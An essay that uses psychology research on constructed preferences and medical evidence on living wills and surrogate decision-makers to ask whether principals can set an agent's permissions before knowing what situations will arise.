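# Can principals specify an agent's permissions before knowing what situations will arise?

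## The question, and the evidence that preferences are formed while choosing

In delegation, one party, the principal, has another party, the agent, act on the principal's behalf. The principal may be a patient, a company or someone planning a holiday, and the agent may be a relative, a contractor or an AI system. A permission is whatever the principal allows the agent to do without asking again. Principals usually give permissions before anyone knows exactly what situations the agent will face, and doctors, lawyers, economists and software engineers have all had to work out how far to rely on such permissions. But in many psychology experiments on choice, people seem to form a preference only when a concrete option is in front of them, which would leave a principal with little to write down beforehand.

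Suppose a woman tells her assistant, who may be a person or a piece of software, to "sort out my trip" to a conference in Lisbon. She can set a standing rule, which permits or forbids a whole class of actions ("no flights above $400"). The assistant can also use her instructions and her earlier trips, all on direct flights, to infer what she would want. That estimate is called learned intent. Or the assistant can ask her to decide when a choice comes up, which is called deferral. Most working arrangements mix these methods ("book anything under $400, otherwise ask me").

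Now the cheap direct flights sell out, leaving a direct flight at $430 and a $310 flight with a five-hour stop in Madrid. Under the standing rule, the agent books the flight through Madrid. Her past trips are a poor guide, because she has never had to pay extra to fly direct. The agent can message her, but she has to read the message before the fare goes up, and her answer may depend on how the agent words the choice.

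If she ends up unhappy in Madrid, the rule may have failed because she didn't foresee that the cheap flights would sell out. Legal philosophers know this problem well. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits a 1958 debate between H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller over an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart held that such a rule has a core of clear applications and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. Fuller replied that a rule's wording can never settle a case by itself. Economists study a similar problem in contracts that omit situations the parties later face.

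But she may instead have foreseen the sold-out flights and had no settled view of what five hours in Madrid are worth to her, writing $400 only because she had to put some number in the rule. More foresight, longer lists and better drafting don't solve this problem, though they do help with unforeseen situations. The experiments below are almost entirely about this second kind of failure. Participants were shown every option and probability, and still gave inconsistent answers.

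### Preference reversals

Standard economic theory assumes that a person ranks their options and that any fair way of asking will reveal the same ranking. Psychologists call the second assumption procedure invariance. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested it in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, using pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest win, the other offered a lower chance of a large win, and the two were worth about the same on average. Participants first chose which bet they would rather play. Later they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

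Here is one pair, with the answers of a male college student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed afterwards. The points converted to money at the end.

| | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 35 in 36 | 11 in 36 |
| Amount to win | 400 points | 1,600 points |
| Amount to lose otherwise | 100 points | 150 points |
| Average result over many plays | 386 points | 385 points |
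| The student's choice, on three occasions | chosen each time | never chosen |
| His final selling price | 400 points | 550 points |

The selling price is meant to be the amount at which he is indifferent between selling the bet and playing it. He priced the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400, which implies that he prefers the long shot. But when asked to choose between them, he took the safe bet. If he prefers more points to fewer, no single preference ordering is consistent with both answers.

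Lichtenstein, who conducted the interview, showed him how she could use his answers to take his points. She could sell him the long shot for 550 points, the price he had put on it, and then swap it for the safe bet, which he liked better. She could then buy the safe bet back for 401 points, one more than his price for it. He would hold no bet and have lost 149 points, and she could start again. Economists call this a money pump. The student understood at once and agreed that he might change something, but he could not find the answer to change. He would still be happier playing the safe bet, and a price of 399 points for the long shot did not feel true to him either.

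He was not unusual. In the largest of the three experiments, 173 male students judged 12 such pairs, with about an hour of other work between choosing and pricing. The figures here come from six pairs that had no bets in common, and the other six gave virtually the same results. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in roughly 83% of those cases they then put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher about 6% of the time. Carelessness would have produced the two inconsistencies at similar rates. The students were not indifferent between the bets either, because they rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed them as when they did not.

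Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the pattern to differences in how people price bets and how they choose between them. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win, which is already in money, and adjusts it downward for the odds and the possible loss. The adjustment is usually too small, so long shots get high prices. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs, supports this account. The larger the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's, the more often people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of .55), but the size of the prize did not affect which bet they chose. The possible losses affected choices but not prices. One participant said that the worth of the long shot "changed because it wasn't being compared with something".

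People still reversed their preferences when they played for real money. Of 14 students who played for cash after long individual instruction, 11 reversed at least once. In the interviews, six of the 11 revised an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after the money pump, and two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic then took the experiment to a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972), where 44 volunteers played with their own money, mostly at five or ten cents a chip. When these players had chosen the safe bet from a favourable pair, they priced the long shot higher 81% of the time.

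In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result. They listed 13 possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed their own experiments to avoid them, but the reversals persisted. Slovic describes this dispute in his 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, and reports a later diagnosis by Amos Tversky, himself and Daniel Kahneman. Only 10% of the reversals in their data came from circular preferences. In the other 90%, the way the question was asked had changed the answer, most often because people overpriced the long shot.

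Slovic's review also extends the finding beyond gambling. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a choice of the programme that saved more lives. Setting a spending limit also means filling in a figure. A principal who writes "no flight above $400" is stating the price at which a direct flight stops being worth it, whereas she would be choosing if she looked at two fares. If the road-safety result carries over, her limit will give too little weight to whatever matters most to her when she chooses.

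Slovic concludes that people construct such preferences while choosing, rather than reading them off a "master list" in the head. They use shortcuts that depend on the task, such as starting from a handy number, giving the most weight to the most important feature, or ignoring differences that seem not to matter. His account covers choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and surgical treatments, though later retellings often omit this limit. Using a comparison he and two colleagues had made earlier, he also advises people who ask others for their values to work as architects, helping to build a defensible answer, rather than as archaeologists digging for one that already exists.

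### Ratings that move during a decision and then move back

The betting experiments compare two ways of asking. *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, by Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, kept the questions nearly the same and looked for change over the course of one decision. Eighty students rated job features, such as a private office or a long commute, on a scale from −5 to +5. They then chose between two job offers. One paid more and gave more holiday, while the other had a shorter commute and a private office. One job was also in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area, and the experiment varied which job had which location.

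Location largely decided which job the students chose. When the job with the private office had the good location, 92% took it, and when it had the bad one, 72% took the other job. The students then rated the features again, and they now thought better of the chosen job's features and less of the other job's, although a job's location has no bearing on the value of a private office. In a second experiment, Simon and colleagues told another 80 students to hold off deciding because one of the firms might be bought out, and collected ratings during the wait. Among students who went on to choose the better-paid job, the ratings had already shifted. Among the others the shift was too small to count, so only one of the two groups provides evidence that the shift comes before commitment.

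How long such shifts last matters to anyone who wants to write a preference down. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) repeated the job choice with 28 students and brought them back a week later. A composite of the students' ratings, with higher scores favouring the job they chose, averaged 0.41 before the offers, 0.95 at the moment of decision and 0.10 after the week. With 82 other students and a second pair of jobs, the shifts had faded within 15 minutes in three of the four groups of choosers. The exception was the group that chose the better-paid job with the long commute and the cubicle, and the researchers had no clear explanation for it.

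These are small studies of imaginary jobs, with nothing at stake. They also support the idea of constructed preference less strongly than their titles suggest. The students' choices matched their initial leanings, which the decision strengthened but did not reverse. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect more lasting change when people face something new to them or repeatedly reconsider a choice.

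Even so, the results suggest that just after a decision is a bad time to set a standing rule. Someone who has just paid extra to fly direct, and then tells the assistant "always book direct", is speaking when the preference is most inflated. Learned intent carries a related risk, because the record of what the principal chose may be sound even though the reasons she gave at the time overstate how much each feature matters to her.

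### Discovered and inherent preferences

Plott, whose attempt to remove the reversals had failed, later reinterpreted them in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His "discovered preference hypothesis" is that people have consistent preferences but must discover them through practice, reflection and feedback. On this view, a person's first answers to an unfamiliar question are short-sighted and unstable, and later answers settle down. Some of the betting evidence fits this hypothesis. Slovic reports that two teams eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Kahneman rejected Plott's argument, as Sugden (2024) notes in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*.

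Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, measured how much practice helps people choose consistently. Thirty-nine students made 12 choices, each from three microwave ovens that differed in price, capacity and power, and then rated every oven. A choice counted as a violation if the student later rated another oven in the same set more highly. Violations fell from 60% in the first six choices to 49% in the last six, and the students also became faster and surer of how much each feature mattered to them. Picking at random would produce violations about two thirds of the time, so the students began close to chance and improved only modestly.

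The kind of practice also mattered. In another of their experiments, 84 students chose between unpleasant noises, earning more or less money depending on how loud and long the noise was. Some had first practiced on easy pairs, in which one noise was clearly the better deal, and others on pairs with a real trade-off. The students who practiced on easy pairs later reported stronger preferences, but their choices were no more consistent. Similarly, a principal who has only ever approved obvious cases may feel ready to write a general rule without being any better able to write one.

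In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar at Stanford, accepts that presentation often influences choice. But he argues that much of the evidence shows only that people find it hard to judge a feature in absolute terms, or to trade one feature against another, and so rely on whatever comparison is at hand. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his paper, reports two further claims he makes: that researchers have favoured methods likely to show construction effects, and that people have many "inherent" preferences, some of them dormant. For example, a traveller who has never slept on a night train may already be disposed to hate it, but discover this only when she tries it. If Simonson is right, she had the preference before the trip but could not have reported it.

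*Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to Simonson, argues that stable preferences are compatible with construction and that the notion of an inherent preference is unclear. The first point is strong, because a person who builds an answer from the same materials each time will keep giving the same answer. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, describe how this could work, with preferences neither fixed nor invented afresh each time. People ask themselves about an option's good points and then its bad ones, or the reverse, and the order affects what they remember. They look first for merits when choosing an option to keep, and first for faults when choosing one to reject.

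Asking people about their preferences can also influence what they choose. Weber and Johnson cite research in which a single question about whether people meant to buy a computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months. An agent that keeps checking with its principal may therefore change what she wants as well as learn it.

Practice makes answers steadier under all of these accounts, so we can't use steadier answers to tell which account is true. This may not matter much for the principal. Whichever account is true, a rule about something she has decided many times, with real trade-offs and consequences, is more likely to hold than a rule about something she has only imagined.

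### A weak claim and a strong claim

The research supports the claim that people's answers about what they want depend partly on how and when someone asks, but it is often taken to support the stronger claim that people had no preference before they were asked.

The casino and road-safety figures are enough to support the weak claim, even without the four decades of failed attempts to explain the reversals away. They don't establish the strong claim, because when a student's choice conflicts with his prices, one of the two, though not both, may still reflect his preference accurately. The job studies count against the strong claim as a general thesis, since ratings collected before the offers already pointed towards the eventual choice. The strong claim is more believable for particular unfamiliar trade-offs, such as what price to put on five hours in Madrid for someone who has never had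 to think about it. The student's inability to say which of his answers was wrong is at least what we would expect if he had no preference to report.

If only the weak claim is true, an advance permission is an imperfect measure of a preference that already exists, and the assistant can reduce the error. It can ask the question in the form the decision will take, showing two sample itineraries instead of asking for a limit. It can also ask in two ways and treat the matter as settled only where the answers agree. Learned intent should become more accurate with more data, because there is a real preference to learn. Deferral is worth the interruption when a choice between actual flights reflects that preference better than the earlier rule. A slanted message could easily distort the choice, as a pre-ticked box can distort a purchase.

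Where the strong claim holds, the woman who writes "$400" has no existing preference to measure. She is making a decision, much as she would in drawing up a budget, rather than predicting what she will want when she sees the fares. The limit binds the assistant because the trip is hers to decide about. An assistant that relies on learned intent has nothing to estimate on that point, however much data it has, and is in effect making up a preference for her. Deferral works a little better because she will know the options when she answers. But she will construct that answer just as she constructed the rule, and whoever words the question will help shape it. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whom Slovic discusses, saw the same problem in medical consent. He argued that a doctor who lays out the options helps build the preference that the doctor then respects, and must do so knowingly and without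 taking over. For the trip, the assistant would need to know whether the limit she set last month or the answer she gives today should count, and further study of her tastes could not settle that.

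## Living wills: treatment instructions written before the illness

A living will is a document in which someone records which medical treatments they would accept or refuse if they became too ill to decide. Most are printed forms with questions about resuscitation, breathing machines, feeding tubes and the like. A living will is therefore a set of standing rules, but it differs from the traveller's $400 limit in one important way. Her assistant can message her when the cheap flights sell out, whereas a doctor can't ask an unconscious patient anything. If the rules don't fit the situation, the decision usually falls to a surrogate, a person who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot. (Psychiatric directives are different again, since some patients write them to overrule what they will say later.)

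A patient can also sign a durable power of attorney for health care, which names in advance a surrogate to make treatment decisions. Living wills and these powers of attorney are both called "advance directives", and "advance care planning" includes the documents and the conversations around them.

GeriPal, a website on geriatrics and palliative care, traces the American enthusiasm for directives to the AIDS epidemic and to two court cases about young women in a persistent vegetative state, Karen Ann Quinlan and Nancy Cruzan. During the epidemic, California law made relatives the default decision-makers for dying men who were often estranged from their families and would have preferred their partners to decide. In 1990 Congress passed the Patient Self-Determination Act, which requires hospitals to ask patients whether they have a directive and to offer information about directives.

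### A chain of five conditions

By 2004, doctors, courts and bar associations were urging people to sign living wills. *Enough* (Fagerlin and Schneider, 2004) sets out the conditions for this policy to work. People must have living wills, know what treatment they would want, and state it clearly. The document must reach whoever is making the decision, and that person must understand and follow it. Fagerlin and Schneider argue that none of these conditions holds and that most never could.

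On the first condition, they estimate that roughly 18% of Americans have a living will. In one study of dialysis patients, 35% had one, though all the patients thought living wills were a good idea. Ignorance and procrastination partly explain these low rates, but many people also prefer to leave the decision to others. In two large studies of patients, 71% and 78% wanted their family and doctor to make the final decision about resuscitation.

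The second condition is hard to meet because people's preferences can depend on how a choice is described. Researchers described the same treatment to 201 elderly people in different ways. The share who wanted it was 12% when the description was negative, 18% when it used the wording of an existing directive, and 30% when it was positive. Over three quarters of the participants changed their minds at least once as the description changed. Many people also lack basic facts. Even after two referendums on assisted suicide in Oregon, only 46% of Oregonians in one survey knew that patients may legally withdraw life-sustaining treatment.

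Schneider tested the third condition by asking people what their living wills said. The most common answer, in full, was "It says I don't want to be a vegetable." Early forms were general statements like this one, which did not settle particular cases. Later forms were detailed questionnaires about treatments that patients did not understand. Some reformers then proposed a "values history", in which the patient describes broad beliefs and doctors work out the answers from them.

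*Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation* surveyed dialysis patients about the care they would value if they became seriously ill, and the most popular answer was care focused on comfort. But most respondents also said they would want life-prolonging care if they had to decide right now. The two answers are compatible, because people on dialysis may not consider themselves seriously ill. A doctor who knew only that a patient would value comfort when seriously ill would still have to guess when that preference began to apply.

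Hospitals often fail the fourth condition. In a review of the charts of 182 patients who had completed a living will before admission, only 26% of the charts recorded the directive accurately, and 16% contained the form. Fagerlin and Schneider consider this the easiest of the five problems to fix, but they think fixing it would not be worthwhile.

The evidence on the fifth condition is the most relevant to delegation in general, because it concerns agents who have the instructions and are willing to follow them. In one experiment, doctors considered a directive that listed specific treatments and came with a named surrogate and a record of an earlier conversation. All of them would withhold resuscitation, but 82% would withhold artificial feeding, 80% antibiotics and 13% pain medication. Joan Teno and colleagues, whose hospital research Fagerlin and Schneider draw on, saw no sign that doctors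 were overruling directives. The doctors thought the directives did not yet apply, because they had not concluded that the patient was "absolutely, hopelessly ill". Doctors often reach that conclusion very late. On the day before death, the median prognosis for a patient with heart failure is still a 50% chance of living another six months. Surrogates predicted patients' choices no better with the living will than without it.

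The argument works well against a policy of getting everyone to sign a living will, but less well against any particular one. A patient who has written a living will, discussed it and given copies to her daughter and her doctor has already met some of the conditions. Fagerlin and Schneider themselves could imagine recommending one to someone whose medical situation is clear, whose crisis is near and whose preferences are specific and strong.

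### Lost, vague or out of date

Suppose a man of 60 signs a form refusing breathing machines, and at 72 he is put on one for pneumonia. The form may have stayed in his lawyer's filing cabinet. The doctor may have read it and decided that he meant to refuse permanent dependence on a machine, not a week's treatment with a good chance of recovery. Or the man may have changed his mind, and told his daughter a month earlier that he would now put up with a lot to see his grandchildren grow up.

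A researcher comparing the form with the treatment would record the same mismatch whether the form was lost, its wording was vague, or the man had changed his mind. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a study in which a quarter of patients received care that was inconsistent with their living wills, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many of them were wronged. A hospital registry would solve the problem of the lost form, and better questions, or a surrogate with authority to interpret the answers, would help with the vague one. But if the man has changed his mind, a registry makes matters worse, because it reliably delivers an instruction he no longer agrees with. He could revise the form, but people often don't notice that their views have changed.

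So a good deal depends on how often treatment preferences change.

### How stable are treatment preferences?

Fagerlin and Schneider rely on a meta-analysis of 11 studies that asked people about life-sustaining treatment more than once, sometimes two years or less apart. On average, 71% of preferences stayed the same, ranging from 57% to 89% across the studies. They also cite evidence that illness and time in hospital change these preferences, including a study by Weissman and colleagues (1999) of people with AIDS in Boston.

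A living will usually covers several treatments. If each instruction has a 71% chance of still matching what the patient wants, and the instructions are independent of each other, the chance that all five instructions in a form still hold is

0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

This estimate is too pessimistic because it assumes that each answer changes independently of the others. Someone who refuses a breathing machine will probably refuse resuscitation for the same reason, and if that reason no longer holds, both answers will change. If all five answers always changed together, the chance of keeping all five would be 71%. Some people's preferences are also more settled than others'. If half of patients had an 89% chance of keeping each answer and the other half had a 53% chance, the average would still be 71%, but 30% of patients would keep all five. The true figure is probably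 somewhere between 18% and 71%, and the published averages aren't enough to narrow that range.

The 71% also includes agreement that would arise by chance. If 80% of people refuse a treatment each time they are asked, but each person's second answer is unrelated to their first, 68% will still give the same answer twice (0.8² + 0.2²), so 71% would be barely better than chance. If opinion divides evenly, chance agreement is only 50%, and 71% suggests that many people do have a lasting view. The same problem affects *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study of frail older people. Being comfortable was important to 89% of them at the start, and 86% rated its importance consistently throughout. Extending life was important to 43% at the start, and only 61% were consistent about it. Broad goals look stable partly because almost everyone shares them. Extending life, which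 people disagree about and which decides many treatments, is the least stable goal.

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) gives a more favourable picture. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences were stable. Hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients were more consistent than older people without a serious illness. People with more education and those who had already taken part in advance care planning were also more consistent. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. The studies defined and measured stability too differently for Auriemma and colleagues to calculate an overall rate.

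If these patterns are right, a refusal by someone who already has the disease is the best candidate for a standing rule, and a form filled in by a healthy 50-year-old at a lawyer's office is a much worse one. This is close to the exception Fagerlin and Schneider make, and it fits the microwave-oven and noise experiments, in which experience helped most when it involved real trade-offs.

A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), reaches a different conclusion. It covers 25 studies of 5,711 patients, all published after the period that earlier reviews covered. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed a goal or preference at least once. Murali and colleagues argue that earlier reviews found stability because the studies they covered questioned patients only twice, a short time apart.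 In the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. The review also found no clear evidence that advance care planning makes preferences more stable.

Some of that rise comes from mistaken answers, which add up as patients are asked more often. Imagine patients who never change their minds but give the wrong answer 10% of the time, because they are tired or misread the question. Asked twice, 18% of them would appear to have changed at least once. Asked seven times, the most in any of these studies, 52% would. Murali and colleagues also used the highest figure whenever a study reported several, which raises their estimates, although a few studies counted patients who dropped out as stable, which lowers them. But mistaken answers can't explain all the changes. Several studies linked changes to patients' health,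 mood and understanding of their prognosis. In one, heart-failure patients with an inaccurate view of their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment.

Some changes also reverse themselves, so two interviews a year apart could miss them. Fagerlin and Schneider describe a study of 18 women in a natural-childbirth class. Before labour most preferred to avoid anaesthesia, during active labour their preferences shifted towards avoiding pain, and after the birth they shifted back. In another study, people's desire for life-sustaining treatment fell after a stay in hospital and had almost returned to its earlier level three to six months later. These temporary changes matter because a living will takes effect during the crisis, when the patient can no longer be asked and her view may be furthest from what she wrote. It is not obvious, though, that the view she would hold in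 the crisis should prevail over the one she held before and would return to afterwards.

### The box that was already ticked

Stability studies show whether an answer lasts, but not whether the patient had a preference before filling in the form. *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) examined this with real, legally valid directives. The 132 patients had incurable lung diseases, including cancer, and no existing directive, and each received one of three forms at random. One form already had an X next to comfort-focused care and next to refusing life-sustaining treatments. Another had the X next to extending life and receiving those treatments. The standard form had nothing marked. The pre-marked options were defaults, which took effect unless the patient crossed them out and initialled another choice.

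| Share of patients who chose | Comfort pre-marked | Nothing pre-marked | Life extension pre-marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort as the overall goal | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| To refuse a feeding tube | 54% | 45% | 26% |
| To refuse resuscitation | 42% | 32% | 20% |

These figures cover the 94 patients whose completed forms entered the main analysis. When Halpern and colleagues included the patients who never returned a form and counted them as not choosing comfort, the shares choosing comfort as their overall goal were 50%, 47% and 31%.

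After the forms came back, an investigator telephoned the patients, explained how the three versions differed, read back their choices and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Two of 95 patients reconsidered. One sent in a new form that changed only the name of his surrogate, and the other never returned one. Satisfaction with the planning was equally high in all three groups. Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preferences about their care at the end of life.

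The default swayed many patients, but plenty resisted it. If we assume that a pre-marked box never drives anyone to the opposite choice, about 43% of these patients would have chosen comfort on either pre-marked form, about 23% would not have chosen it on either, and the other third would have taken whichever option had the X. These shares are rough because each form had only about 30 patients. Some patients may have read the X as medical advice, which is reasonable to rely on when the form comes from a hospital. Some may also have stuck to their choice to avoid redoing the paperwork, since the telephone call came after they had signed the form before witnesses.

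Other experiments have also found that patients tend to choose the pre-marked option. Halpern led a larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), in which 264 patients returned valid forms. Patients chose comfort care 64% of the time when it was pre-marked, 50% when nothing was, and 38% when life extension was. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports a similar experiment with Chinese cancer patients, in which 33% chose life-prolonging treatment when comfort care was the default and 66% when life-prolonging treatment was.

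*Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* describes a randomized trial in which seriously ill hospital patients who were encouraged to deliberate made much the same choices as those who had to answer on instinct. Patients may have gut preferences that reflection doesn't change, or deliberation may give them nothing new to go on when they have never experienced the treatments. In either case, telling people to think carefully before they sign is unlikely to remove the influence of the form.

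### Does planning change the care people receive?

Defenders of directives cite the outcomes of people who had them. GeriPal summarises two studies from 2010 that revived the case for directives after *Enough*. Silveira and colleagues interviewed the next of kin of 3,746 Americans who had died at 60 or older. About three in ten of those who died had needed a major treatment decision and been unable to make it. Of these, 68% had an advance directive, so the first of the five conditions was no longer failing badly, at least among older people. Of those who had asked for comfort care, 97% received it, while 50% of those who had asked for all possible care received that.

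The 97% is weaker evidence than it seems, because it relies on relatives' memories. Some of these patients would also have received comfort care without a directive, because by then their doctors thought further treatment pointless. Requests for full treatment are a harder test, because others may be inclined to withhold it, and only half of these requests succeeded. A prohibition is easier to follow than an instruction to provide a treatment, which may be unavailable or no longer able to help.

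Detering and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 309 Australian hospital patients aged 80 or over. A trained facilitator helped half of them think through and record their wishes. Among the 56 patients who died within six months, staff followed the wishes of 25 of the 29 who had a facilitator and 8 of the 27 who did not. The difference is large, but GeriPal rightly notes that 56 deaths are too few to be conclusive.

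Larger trials were disappointing. Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021), in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, reviewed three decades of work and concluded that planning does not improve care at the end of life. They cite a review of 80 systematic reviews that found no evidence that planning brought care closer to patients' wishes, followed by five large randomized trials in which planning made no meaningful difference to patients' quality of life, use of health care or receipt of the care they wanted. Morrison, Meier and Arnold are all palliative-care doctors, which gave their criticism extra weight. They break the process into eight steps that must all succeed, adding several to Fagerlin and Schneider's list. For example, surrogates must set aside their own wishes and decide as the patient would have, and the health system must provide the care the patient wanted.

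One of those five trials does not belong on the list, though the other four still support the critics. Morrison and colleagues describe all five as comparing planning with usual care. That is true of *Advance care planning in patients with advanced cancer*, a trial in six European countries in which some patients had scripted conversations with trained facilitators and the rest had usual care. But the 515-patient trial is Halpern's second test of defaults, in which every group received a directive. Changing what patients chose on the form did not change how long they later spent in hospital or where they died. This result counts against the forms, but it can't show whether having a form is better than having none.

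Morrison and colleagues also think planning can do harm. They write that during the COVID-19 pandemic, overwhelmed hospitals based some treatment decisions on old documents when they should have talked to patients or surrogates. They would rather have people appoint a surrogate early and have doctors learn to discuss real decisions well when they arise. This would replace the standing rule with deferral to another person.

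Some of the replies dispute the inference from the trials. In *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*, Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues shared Morrison's disappointment with the research but rejected the conclusion of his earlier editorial. Other replies disagree about what planning is for. Rebecca Sudore, a geriatrician, and a group of researchers who run trials of planning responded that it should prepare patients and those close to them to communicate and make decisions, according to UCSF, her university. On Alex Smith and Eric Widera's podcast, Sudore went further, saying that she doesn't need a checkbox form and wants to know who the patient is and what makes life worth living for them.

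Arnold objected on the same podcast that "advance" originally meant planning for the time when patients could no longer decide, so that their treatment would still match their goals. The disagreement seems to be about what planning is for. If it is for preparation, then trials that found no better match between wishes and treatment don't refute it. But its defenders have then given up the promise of a better match, which persuaded legislators to promote living wills, and they need to show that preparation achieves something else. One possibility is patient satisfaction. In Detering's trial, 93% of the patients who had a facilitator were satisfied with their hospital stay, compared with 65% of the others.

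The most recent research hasn't resolved this. Hickman, Stump and colleagues (2025) trained existing staff in 64 nursing homes to lead planning conversations and compared these homes with 64 others (*Outcomes of a Pragmatic Randomized Clinical Trial of an Advance Care Planning Program*). Residents with dementia went to hospital 9% less often in the homes with the programme, but the plausible range ran from 21% less to 5% more. Staff had held conversations with only 21% of those residents, so the trial is better evidence of how hard such programmes are to run than of what a conversation achieves. Fewer hospital visits are also a doubtful measure of success, since some residents may want to go to hospital.

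Other recent work aims to get more people to discuss their wishes and sign directives. *Nursing Roles in Early Integration of Palliative and Supportive Care*, a 2026 review, reports a trial of 672 patients in which nurse-led care raised the share with a completed directive from 18% to 43%. Gotkine and Sohrabi (2026), in *Patient-, Clinician-Directed Nudges Increase Rates of Serious Illness Conversations in Oncology Setting*, describe prompts to cancer patients and their doctors that made such conversations more common. De Marco (2026), in *New Medicare rule could make end-of-life care conversations more common, doctors say*, writes that Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, has proposed making hospitals report whether patients' end-of-life preferences are on record. Such a rule can reduce the number of missing documents, but it would also count as a success a form that a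 patient signed years ago and no longer agrees with. On the podcast, Susan Hickman described a nursing-home resident whose order for comfort measures had been in the chart for seven years.

The two sides largely agree that older and seriously ill people should name a surrogate. Sudore and Hickman call that advance care planning, and Morrison told them they could call it that if they liked. But naming someone on a form does little to prepare that person to decide. Sudore said relatives often arrive at a meeting in intensive care without knowing that the patient had chosen them.

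## Relatives and prediction models that decide for patients

A daughter who learns that she is her father's surrogate when he is in intensive care could choose what she thinks is best for him, what she would want in his place, or what she thinks he would have chosen. American law generally requires her to choose as he would have. This standard, called substituted judgment, is the medical version of learned intent.

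*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of the standard. The first is the counterfactual question of what this patient would decide in these circumstances if he were able to. The second is the moral claim that the answer should determine his treatment.

Even people who know a patient well can find it very hard to tell what the patient would have wanted. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. One side may be wrong, or S may never have formed a view about tube feeding for either side to be right about.

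### How often relatives are right

Because an unconscious patient can't confirm a surrogate's guess, researchers ask competent people which treatments they would want in imaginary illnesses, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises the 2006 systematic review of 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin the law would appoint, and in several studies doctors did worse than surrogates. A later review of dementia scenarios, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median accuracy of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

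As with the stability figures for living wills, an accuracy score like 68% means little if most patients give the same answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of hypothetical strokes, 195 of 200 patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. Their surrogates predicted 192 answers correctly, three fewer than a stranger who guessed "yes" for everyone. When the choice was between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot, the surrogates got 174 right, while a stranger who always guessed "no" to the procedure would have got 181.

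*Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices* (Smucker, Houts and colleagues, 2000) made a similar comparison with 401 outpatients aged 65 or older. The most common answer predicted what a patient wanted as accurately as the patient's own surrogate did. Shalowitz and his co-authors then tried a rule based on American opinion surveys. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and does not want it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%.

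The scenarios in that comparison were easier than average, since many involved familiar situations such as coma, and the rule covered only health states on which public opinion was already known. The rule and relatives can also be equally accurate on average but make different mistakes. The rule is wrong about everyone who would want to be kept alive in a hopeless coma. A daughter may make more mistakes about ordinary preferences but still know that her father, for religious reasons, would want doctors to do everything they could.

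### Directives and discussions don't reliably help

Relatives who guess badly might do better if they saw what the patient wrote. *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001) tested this with 401 outpatients aged 65 or older and their chosen surrogates, mostly spouses and children. The surrogates predicted the patients' wishes about four life-sustaining treatments in nine illness scenarios. One randomly assigned group had no directive to consult, while the other four first read one that the patient had completed. The directive covered either specific scenarios or general values, and the surrogates either discussed it with the patient or did not.

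None of the four approaches made surrogates significantly more accurate for any treatment or scenario. But among pairs in which the patient had no earlier directive, discussion made surrogates feel more comfortable and seem to understand the patient better. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites similar evidence that surrogates are less likely to say they don't know what the patient would want after such conversations. That could be harmful, because a surrogate who wrongly thinks she knows may not look for more evidence.

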